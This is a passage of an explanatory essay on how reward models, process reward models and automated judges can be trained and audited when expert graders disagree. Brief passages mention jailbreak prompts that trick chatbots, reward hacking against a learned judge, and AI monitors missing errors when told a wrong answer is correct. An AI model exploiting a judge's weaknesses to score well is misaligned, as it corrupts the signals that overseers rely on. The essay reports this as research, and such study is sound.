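The surprisingly popular method requires graders to predict one another's answers, which few teams ask them to do. An older method needs only their labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to combine the histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients. Nobody knew the patients' true answers, so Dawid and Skene estimated them together with the doctors' error rates.

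### Estimating truths and graders together

The method gives each grader a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. If the labels are "error" and "fine", the table records how often the grader flags steps that really are faulty and how often they flag steps that are sound. The procedure then runs in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of each step, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each grader's labels with the guesses to fill in their table.
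3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each step is faulty.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the numbers stop changing.

The third stage uses Bayes' rule. For each possible truth, it multiplies how common that truth is by the probability of each grader's label if that truth held. Suppose half of all steps are faulty, a grader who is right 95% of the time says "error", and two graders who are each right 60% of the time say "fine".

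- If the step is faulty: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076
- If the step is fine: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009

The probability of an error is 0.076 ÷ (0.076 + 0.009) = 0.89, so the accurate grader's label outweighs the other two. If only one step in ten were faulty, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.48.

Keeping two error rates per grader also captures bias. If a strict grader flags every faulty step and many sound ones, her "error" is weak evidence, but her "fine" is nearly conclusive. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), note that a grader who says "fine" 90% of the time, whatever the truth, has no effect on the result. They applied the method to crowd workers' judgements of what a word meant in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per item. Most of the resulting labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had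 agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as data collected the conventional way.

Researchers still compare new methods with this one, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) does. But the older method assumes that every item has one true label, so a figure of 99% means that the label is probably the true one if a true one exists.

### What the method does to a smaller school

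Suppose five doctors grade 100 steps and never slip. Three of them accept applying a trial's results to older patients, and two don't.

| Kind of step | Number | Three doctors | Two doctors | Method's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | 30 | Error | Error | Error |
| Clearly sound | 50 | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Applies a result to older patients | 20 | Fine | Error | Fine |

Starting from the majority vote, the method labels 30 steps faulty and 70 sound. The three doctors match these labels exactly, while the other two graders seem to raise false alarms on 20 of the 70 sound steps, or 29%. Recalculating the labels with these error rates changes nothing, so the method stops, having counted the other two graders' different standard as error.

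This can leave the smaller school worse off than ordinary voting does. Suppose a later panel has both of the strict doctors and one of the others, and the step again concerns older patients. Under a majority vote, the step would count as an error. Dawid and Skene's method would give only about a 5% probability of an error, even if it assumed that the third doctor misses 1% of real errors.

The cause is the model's assumption that graders' labels are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption. The two strict doctors' supposed false alarms always fall on the same steps, which would be very unlikely if the doctors were making mistakes independently. The model also has trouble when graders are experts in different subjects. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced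 Labels* (2013) considers two groups of graders, each 80% accurate on one type of item and guessing on the other. One table per grader can't describe such people, and simple majority voting does better.

*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) tries to model graders without assuming that each task has a single correct answer. Its model groups similar answers to each task and rates graders as reliable if their answers usually fall in large groups. Tian and Zhu tested it on 402 online workers, whose tasks included counting the people in a picture of 65 small human-like drawings. Most said about 65, but some said zero, presumably because they thought drawings aren't people. The model identifies both groups but always rates the larger one as more reliable, so a small school that dissents consistently would still get a poor score.

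### Training on soft labels

A team can instead leave the disagreement in the training data. With soft labels, the stroke step enters training as 40% "error" and 60% "fine", and the model learns to predict those proportions. The usual measure of how badly it does is *cross-entropy*:

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of graders who chose label k, and qₖ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. For the stroke step, the loss is 0.67 if the model predicts 40% "error" and 1.85 if it predicts 1%. If the team had stored only the majority label, the losses would be 0.51 and 0.01, so training would push the model towards certainty. A reward model can also learn a distribution of scores instead of a single score.

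Evidence that soft labels help is mixed. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Peterson and colleagues in which soft labels helped image classifiers perform better on pictures unlike those in their training data. In the hate-speech experiment described earlier, soft labels barely helped a model match the majority.

Soft labels require several grades per item, but the team doesn't need to know who gave them. Five grades give only a rough estimate of how a profession is divided. If it is evenly divided, a random panel of five will still split five to zero or four to one about three times in eight. A soft label of 60% also looks the same whether it came from five doctors or 500. A distribution over the possible proportions could record the difference. Gruber and colleagues call this a distributional label and think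 it is the least studied kind.

More importantly, proportions don't record who disagrees. Doctors may split 60 to 40 on each of two steps even though one dispute is about older patients, the other is about side effects, and different doctors object each time.

### One output for each grader

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model to predict each grader's labels separately. A shared language network turns a text into numbers, and a small output layer for each grader turns those numbers into a prediction of that grader's label. Training uses whichever labels exist, so no grader has to label every text. If the team needs a single answer, it can take a vote among the predicted labels.

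They tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had checked for hate speech, about three per post. The model reached an F1 of 59.5 out of 100 in predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. One possible reason is that majority labels are inconsistent when different panels grade similar posts, whereas each person may be fairly consistent. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and gave a lower F1 of 53.5, because each learned from only one person's labels.

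The gain in F1 is small. More usefully for contested items, disagreement among the predicted labels tracked disagreement among the real graders better than the ordinary model's confidence did. A team could use the predicted disagreement to identify divisive items and send them to a person.

The method needs many labels from each grader. Those 18 people had labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. On a second dataset, with 82 graders and six emotions, the model beat the ordinary one on only two emotions. Twenty-nine of the graders had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. When the researchers kept only the 53 graders with more than 1,000 labels, the model did better on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

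Grouping graders reduces the amount of data needed from each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters graders by how often they agree and trains one output per cluster. This did better than both majority labels and separate models of each grader, and took fewer resources to train than the separate models. The method seems well suited to graders from different schools of thought, since the team doesn't have to know in advance what divides them.

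### Choosing a jury

Even if a model can predict every grader's judgment, someone has to decide whose judgments count, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives that choice to the user. The user specifies who fills the twelve seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, or particular individuals. The system picks suitable graders from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new item and averages the results. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict and how often the juries differed. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

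Like a film recommendation system, the model predicts how a particular person will rate something. It combines the text, the traits of the grader's groups and what it has learned about that individual. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people.

| What the model knew about the grader | Average error on one person's rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
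| Group traits such as race, gender and politics | 0.81 |
| Group traits and the individual's own ratings | 0.61 |

Errors partly cancel when the system averages its predictions for several people. For panels of ten, the average error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a standard model that had no information about who was on the panel. The method also narrowed a gap between groups. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black graders and 0.87 for white graders, while jury learning's was 0.65 and 0.60.

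Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as juries drawn from the dataset would have had, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better.

For the stroke drug, a hospital could ask for a jury of doctors who treat older patients, or for equal numbers from the two schools. The hospital would have to defend either choice, but other people could see it and object. The method also needs a lot of data. This dataset had 17,280 graders, each of whom gave at least 20 ratings and answered a questionnaire about their background. Few collections of expert judgements are near that size.

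### Scoring without a gold label

Measuring accuracy against a majority label penalises a model for correctly predicting dissent, so the Learning with Disagreements competitions compare predictions with the graders' actual labels. In the third edition, held in 2025, models predicted the distribution of labels for each item in one task and the label a specific grader would give in the other.

Leonardelli and colleagues, who ran it, stopped using cross-entropy as a score because earlier research had found it can behave counterintuitively. It also doesn't give a perfect prediction a score of 0, as the 0.67 for the stroke step shows. For unordered labels they used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 20% "error" and 80% "fine" for the stroke step would score 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For rating scales they used the *Wasserstein distance*,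 which also depends on how far along the scale each share would have to move. If everyone gave a remark 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, a prediction that everyone would give it a 4 scores 1, and a prediction that everyone would give it a 1 scores 4. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

Fifteen teams entered. The table gives the errors in predicting individual graders, where 0 is perfect. The measures differ between datasets, so figures are comparable only within a row.

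| Task | Graders | Always predicting the commonest label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Natural language inference (VariErr) | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The best system overall, Opt-ICL, showed a language model as many of a grader's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt and asked it to predict the next one. But it predicted individual judgements of irony only slightly better than a fixed guess, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Systems did much better on two datasets labelled by four graders, who had each labelled hundreds of items. The leading systems on those datasets also used the graders' written explanations, so the number of labels may not fully explain the improvement.

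The top three teams predicted individual graders' judgments first and derived their distributions from those, which suggests that knowing which graders disagree helps to predict how many will. But every grader in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new doctor's judgments.

### Can a language model predict disagreement by itself?

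Most teams can't afford repeated grading, so it would help if a language model could predict which items people will disagree on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. It compared models' predictions of the share of people who would choose a label with the real shares.

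Models trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* practise on problems such as mathematics and coding and get a reward when a program confirms the answer. The study compared DeepSeek's R1 models, which were trained this way, with models of the same size and base that had learned from human feedback. On items where at least a third of graders had dissented, the R1 models came closer to the graders' true split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items the results were mixed.

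Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Asking the models trained on human feedback to think step by step usually improved their predictions, while forcing the R1 models to think longer rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model focus on the objective parts of its instructions. They read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model diverged. In 85% of them, the R1 model's reasoning relied on everyone applying the guidelines the same way, while the other model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account.

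That explanation is plausible, but 40 cases can't establish it. The test on divisive items is also easy to pass without understanding. The minority's share was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over sizes, every group of language models in the study did worse than that. The result may therefore mainly show that the R1 models gave more extreme answers. These models are also well behind today's best, which may behave differently.

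Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the best language models on most of the datasets. A model's confidence in an answer also doesn't measure how many graders will disagree with it. A model can be certain, and correct, that most doctors will accept the stroke step, whether 4% or 40% of them will object.

### Too few labels, crude traits and shared mistakes

These methods have mostly worked where many people made quick judgements about short texts. Expert grading is slower. The HealthBench physicians averaged about 330 verdicts each, well below the 1,000 that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used as a cut-off. Rare labels make the shortage worse. If a grader checks 330 steps and flags 2% of them, a model gets only six or seven examples of what that person considers an error.

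The jury learning results suggest that background information about graders helps only a little to fill the gap. Group traits accounted for less than a third of the improvement over the standard model (0.09 of 0.29). Opt-ICL improved very little with demographics once it had examples of a person's labels, though a smaller model in the same competition did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. It would probably be better to have all the experts grade the same few dozen items, chosen to reveal their standards, such as how far they would extrapolate from a trial.

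A more basic objection is that a model of someone's judgements includes their mistakes. Gruber and colleagues say that much of the research on soft labels treats all variation as valid. Random slips do limited harm to a model with one output per grader, because they can't be predicted from the text. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the model can learn them perfectly and present them as the grader's perspective. An example is a grader who always rates the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. Dawid and Skene's method has the opposite fault, because it would count a grader's consistent and defensible standard as a bias.

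A team could combine the two approaches by clustering the graders first and then estimating each person's errors relative to their own cluster. In the example of the 100 steps, both schools would be rated perfectly accurate. The method needs several graders in each school, because if a school has only two members and they disagree, the labels don't show which one made the error. People who share a misconception also agree with one another, so they would form a cluster. To find out whether a cluster is a school of thought or a common mistake, someone has to ask its members for their reasons, as the court did in *Bolitho*.

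## What does a reward model learn when its graders disagree?

Most reward models can't group graders who judge alike, because the training data doesn't record who gave which verdict. Developers typically show a grader two answers to the same request, note which one the grader prefers, and train the model to give that answer a higher score. What the model learns when graders disagree depends on the formula that turns preferences into scores.

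### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that odds multiply. If graders prefer answer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each answer can have a single score r, called its reward, and the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

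r(A) − r(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that a grader prefers A. Solving for P gives the form that most papers print:

P = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize cross-entropy, the same loss used with soft labels. If a share p of the graders prefer A, the slope of that loss with respect to the gap is P − p, where P is the predicted probability that a grader prefers A. The loss is therefore lowest when P equals p.

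Suppose three of the five doctors prefer an answer that recommends the stroke drug for the 78-year-old, and two prefer one that advises waiting for a trial in older patients. Then p is 0.6 and the best gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. If the team stores only the majority label, p becomes 1. The slope is negative at every gap because P never reaches 1, so training keeps widening the gap. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops or the developers penalise large rewards.

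Even a correct reward gap between answers A and B can produce a one-sided chatbot. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If the strength of the penalty is β, training that perfectly optimises this objective multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A over B by e^(gap ÷ β). A chatbot that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up at 60/40 with β = 1, but at about 98/2 with β = 0.1.

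A gap of 0.41 also doesn't show why the doctors split. All five may find the answers nearly equal and choose A 60% of the time, or three could always choose A while two always choose B. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases because the loss depends only on the overall share of choices for A. A second round of grading would distinguish the two cases, since unsure doctors would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But a model that gives each answer a single score can't represent that difference.

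### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the grader was or how they read the instructions. They prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that graders prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common.

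In their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by fifty points for the other 20%. On average, users gain 9.2 points (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1). But the answer that leaves out the grants wins 80% of the comparisons, so the answer that mentions them gets a reward that is lower by ln 4, or 1.39. Each comparison records which answer the user preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

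The two rankings agree if the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every answer, so ordinary grading mistakes need not distort the ranking. Counting strength of feeling is also risky, because it gives the most influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

With three or more answers, Borda counts can also depart from majority rule. Suppose the five doctors rank three answers about the 78-year-old.

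| Answer | Three doctors | Two doctors | Average share of wins | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Give the drug | 1st | 3rd | 60% | 1.24 |
| B: Give it, but say that the evidence comes from younger patients | 2nd | 1st | 70% | 1.55 |
| C: Wait for a trial in older patients | 3rd | 2nd | 20% | 0 |

Answer A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but B gets the highest reward because all five doctors prefer it to C. The rewards imply that A beats B only 42% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counts can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest, as happens here.

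In this case the result may be welcome, since no doctor ranks B last. But it depends on including C, because A would have had the higher reward if the team had compared only A and B. The three doctors could also give A the highest reward by pretending to rank B last, which would cut B's average to 40%.

### How often do preferences diverge?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of chatbot answers for which they had each grader's verdict. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if graders preferred different answers and at least one of the preferences was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

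They then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Disagreement over a single pair could have several causes, and the table leaves out the rarer ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
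| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Xu and colleagues cite this analysis for their claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements. But the last row of the table covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which graders may miss or weigh differently. It doesn't measure how often graders were careless. Most of the requests were also everyday, and people who disagree about how long an answer should be may still agree about whether its reasoning is sound.

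The researchers trained some Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and others on every grader's label. In theory, the second method should give contested pairs smaller gaps between the two answers' scores. On MultiPref, it made the model less certain about pairs that graders agreed on, lowering the average probability of its favoured answer from 0.79 to 0.67. But with either method, the gaps for contested pairs were similar to those for agreed pairs, and using small gaps to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than chance.

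One possible reason is that a reward model scores new answers using patterns in old ones. If graders usually prefer longer answers, the model may rate a long answer well above a short one even when people would disagree about that pair. An automated judge had the same problem on MultiPref, where it named a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs where graders agreed.

### Rewards with a spread

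To represent contested answers, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a range of rewards for each answer, with a mean and a variance. The predicted difference between two answers' rewards is then a bell curve. The area under the curve between −0.5 and 0.5 is the predicted share of ties, the areas between 0.5 and 1.5 on either side of zero are the share of slight preferences, and the areas beyond 1.5 are the share of strong preferences. Training adjusts the curves to match these shares to the graders' labels.

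Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that almost no graders will strongly prefer A and virtually none will strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 37% will strongly prefer A and 25% will strongly prefer B. A single-score model would give A the same small advantage in both cases.

On MultiPref, this method picked the graders' preferred answer 66% of the time, the same as an ordinary reward model. It was better at spotting contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one that graders agreed on, it would rank the contested pair as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for a coin toss. A related model, which predicted how many graders would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are gains, but a team using either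 model to find disputed reasoning would still miss a lot of it.

A wide spread in the predicted scores can mean either that individual graders are unsure or that they are split into confident camps. A single bell curve can't show two camps, but a model that predicts the share of graders who give each score can.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had built an earlier version and suggested using the spread to make a chatbot more cautious. They trained on a mix of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. Their ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, requests written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions. For disputed reasoning, the same rule would let a sizeable minority of graders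 nearly veto an answer, whether or not their objection was sound.

### Grading each step

A preference between two whole answers doesn't show which step a grader objected to. A *process reward model* scores each step separately. The best-known early dataset for training one is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, neutral or negative. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. "Neutral" covered ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion, so the researchers could decide later how to count them. A model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

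For most of the project, labellers had to pass a 30-question test by agreeing with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. In mathematics, a test like this mostly screens out people who miss mistakes, but giving it to the five doctors could screen out everyone who belonged to a different school of thought from the researchers.

The scoring rule also handles contested steps badly. Lightman and colleagues' model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If a step gets 0.6 because 60% of experts accept it, three such steps reduce the solution's score to 0.22. A writer who states three debatable assumptions could therefore score worse than one who makes the same assumptions without stating them, unless the model also penalises missing steps.

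Experts often disagree about where an error is, even in technical subjects. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise looked for the first error in each solution. The team added graders until three agreed, up to five, and discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three graders agreed. In a small pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six graders checked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of graders agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. The graders disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, in which the writer tries an approach and abandons it. A process reward model learns from labels on exact steps, where agreement in the pilot was lowest.

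### Law, philosophy and medicine

Process reward models trained on mathematics don't transfer well to subjects with more room for disagreement. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each exam question several times, then weighted the votes for each answer by a reward model's scores for the reasoning steps. A leading mathematics-trained model raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics but by less than half a point in both law and philosophy. VersaPRM, which they trained on steps from many subjects, raised accuracy in law by 7.9 points.

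VersaPRM's labels came from another language model, which was given the official exam answer. When the researchers checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "correct" verdicts and 70% of its "incorrect" ones. Without the official answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement with its "correct" verdicts fell to 7%. The method therefore depends heavily on an answer key, and some questions, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, don't have one.

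A grader who knows the answer can also rely on it instead of checking the argument. When Yeadon and colleagues gave AI monitors the correct answers to the physics problems, the monitors caught far more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but did not clearly improve on flawed solutions with right ones. When the researchers instead told the monitors that a wrong answer was correct, the share of such solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. On a contested question, labels made this way might mostly record whether an argument reached the conclusion the labeller had been given.

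Court rulings can serve as an answer key for legal reasoning. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) used 58,130 Hong Kong cases. GPT-4 scored each reasoning step for correctness and for how far it advanced the argument. A third score measured how often the model reached the court's actual decision when it continued from that step. The lowest of the three scores became the step's label, so a sound step in an argument for the losing side could still get a low score. The dataset leaves out the two appeal courts because their case descriptions were often incomplete, but those courts probably hear many of the cases in which judges disagree about the law.

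For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical reasoning, for example by deleting a safety check, and had 86 physicians review the results. On a sample graded twice, physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). But the team adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate items because their corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections may have been mistaken, but others may have been defensible. The researchers published the original labels, so others can look into this.

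The resulting reward model found 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 53% of those with a missing prerequisite. Training without the physicians' reviews lowered the share of errors it found by about 7 percentage points.

Other teams choose a standard in advance. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards medical reasoning for following the principles of evidence-based medicine, such as appraising the evidence before applying it. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes a model that checks steps against clinical guidelines. In law, Franzone and colleagues compare answers by a fixed list of criteria that puts support from the supplied passages before legal correctness. About two-thirds of their 3,600 comparisons ended in ties, which they discarded. A written standard makes labels consistent and lets outsiders see which side the team has taken, but it also trains the reward model to score the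 other side as wrong.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Franzone and colleagues' dataset of the same name, kept only pairs for which a human checker agreed with an automatic preference. In a small double-blind check, people agreed on only 65% of the pairs that involved legal analysis.

### A judge trained on ratings of arguments

LMCA, the collection of expert-rated objections to philosophical and other positions, allows training on contested reasoning without an answer key. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, reports an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. For each objection, the model assigned a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating was the probability-weighted average of the digits.

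The reward model learns to match a bell-shaped target centred on the expert's rating. If the expert gave 0.7, most of the weight would go on 7, with less on 6 and 8 and very little on 1, so a near miss brings only a small penalty. The shape also stops the model from reaching the right average with the wrong distribution, such as by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale to predict a middling rating.

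This target accounts for imprecision in an expert's rating but not for disagreement between experts. Graders gave one LMCA objection, about forcing households to move, overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70. A bell curve centered on the middle of that range would put the most weight on a rating that may not reflect either side's view.

Training closed about half the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, in ranking unseen objections. The model improved on all five data splits. On one of them, longer training cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053.

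Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. On one test set, the untrained model gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of equally weak human-written ones. After training, it rated none of them that high. The untrained model may have overrated fluent, confident prose. But automated judges had also helped select the model-written objections for LMCA, which may have favoured ones that such judges overrate. Rewording the objections didn't remove the gains, so the trained model hadn't just memorised phrases, though it could still rely on superficial features that rewording leaves intact.

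The researchers hope to use judges like this as reward models but expect *reward hacking* to be a major challenge. A model trained against the judge may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of reasoning better. The untrained judge, for example, scored weak model-written objections too highly. A judge that has learned to reject those objections may still accept new bad ones that a model develops during training to score well.

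### What can a trainer do with contested items?

A team with the doctors' three-to-two verdict has at least four options.

| Choice | What the reward model learns | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Nothing from this pair | Guidance on disputed cases |
| Keep the majority label with less weight | The drug answer is better | The minority's verdict |
| Keep the distribution | A 60/40 split | Who disagreed, and why |
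| Train for each group | Two opposite preferences | A single ranking, and data for each group |

Dropping contested items is common, as the mathematical, medical and legal datasets show. It makes sense if the graders were confused or the item was unanswerable. But the reward model will still have to score similar answers later, and it will do so by generalizing from items that were easier to agree on. Test scores on the remaining items will also overstate the model's reliability.

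Giving a contested pair less weight doesn't change the answer the reward model is trained towards. If the team multiplies the loss for a majority label by 0.2, training on that pair still pushes the gap between the two scores upwards without limit, only more slowly. Low weights are more useful when the team has independent reason to think a label is careless.

Keeping the distribution of grades avoids that false certainty but also preserves the graders' mistakes. Someone also has to decide what the chatbot should do when the grades vary widely. Choosing the answer with the highest average grade favours the larger group, while choosing the safest answer gives power to objectors.

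Training for several groups preserves the most information. The team can then give each user the answer that fits the standard they chose, or look for one that every group finds acceptable. Xu and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the group the model serves worst. Of the three answers about the stroke drug, it would probably select the one that recommends the drug but mentions the younger patients. The same rule would also protect a group united by a misconception. This approach also requires records of who gave each label, or at least which standard they used, and many datasets don't include them.

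Xu and colleagues also suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A chatbot could recommend one course of action and explain why some experts would reject it. To teach this with comparisons, the team would have to include such answers among those it shows graders.

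## How should an audit treat reasoning that has no single right verdict?

A chatbot's reasoning still needs checking even if the chatbot learns to explain why some experts would reject its advice. Developers often use an automated judge for this, so an audit has to check the judge too, usually by counting how often its verdicts match the gold labels. As with the stroke step, this can penalise a judge for a verdict that some experts share.

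### Asking for every reasonable answer

Part of the problem is that most projects use *forced choice*, in which a grader has to pick one option even if two seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking instead for a *response set*, which is every option the grader considers reasonable. They use *rating indeterminacy* to mean that an item has more than one such option.

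Suppose the five doctors split three to two when they have to choose. Their response sets could reveal two very different situations.

| What the doctors think | Forced choice | Share whose response set includes each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three accept only "fine", two accept only "error" | 60% fine, 40% error | 60% fine, 40% error |
| All five find both verdicts reasonable | 60% fine, 40% error | 100% fine, 100% error |

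An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), proves that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices like these, even if the graders make no mistakes. When there are only two verdicts, adding a third option such as "either is reasonable" is enough to record the difference.

Forcing graders to choose one verdict can also make the worse judge look better. In an invented example, graders check 100 steps. On 40 of them, every grader finds both verdicts reasonable but picks "fine", perhaps because people are reluctant to call something an error.

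| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps with one reasonable verdict | Right on 50 | Right on 58 |
| 40 steps with two reasonable verdicts | "Fine" on all 40 | "Error" on all 40 |
| Matches the gold label | 90% | 58% |
| Gives a reasonable verdict | 90% | 98% |

Judge A makes ten real mistakes and Judge B makes two, but A scores much higher against the gold labels because it tends to pick the same verdict as the graders on the 40 steps where either verdict is reasonable. Counting any reasonable verdict as correct puts B ahead, but this test is lenient, since a judge could choose at random on those 40 steps without lowering its score. A stricter test asks the judge for its own response set, meaning all the verdicts it considers reasonable for a step, and compares that with the graders' set.

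Guerdan and colleagues compared methods for selecting a judge across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the judge selected by the usual forced-choice method performed 31% worse than the one selected by their method.

The earlier version shows how much results can depend on information that forced choice doesn't collect. It used a public collection of online comments whose graders had each picked one label, so the researchers had to assume how often people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. When they assumed a rate of 0%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same allow-or-block decisions as people 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. When they assumed 40%, the figures were 42% and 100%. Both models are old, but the ranking of a newer pair could reverse for the same reason.

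In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three grades per item instead of one helped more than anything else they varied. When graders could record that both answers were reasonable, one grade per item worked about as well as three without that option. Forcing graders to pick one answer harmed the selection of a judge more than their accidental errors did, probably because those errors tend to lower every judge's score. But in these simulations, all graders made such errors equally often.

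With response sets, a timid grader can tick every option, so any judge's verdict counts as correct. Auditors would still need to ask graders for reasons, as in the sentence-pair study, where graders explained each label and later reviewed the explanations.

### Is the judge as good as another grader?

A judge that matches the majority 80% of the time might sound mediocre, but individual graders may do no better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with each person in turn:

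1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each item, it checks whether the judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining graders.
3. It calculates how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
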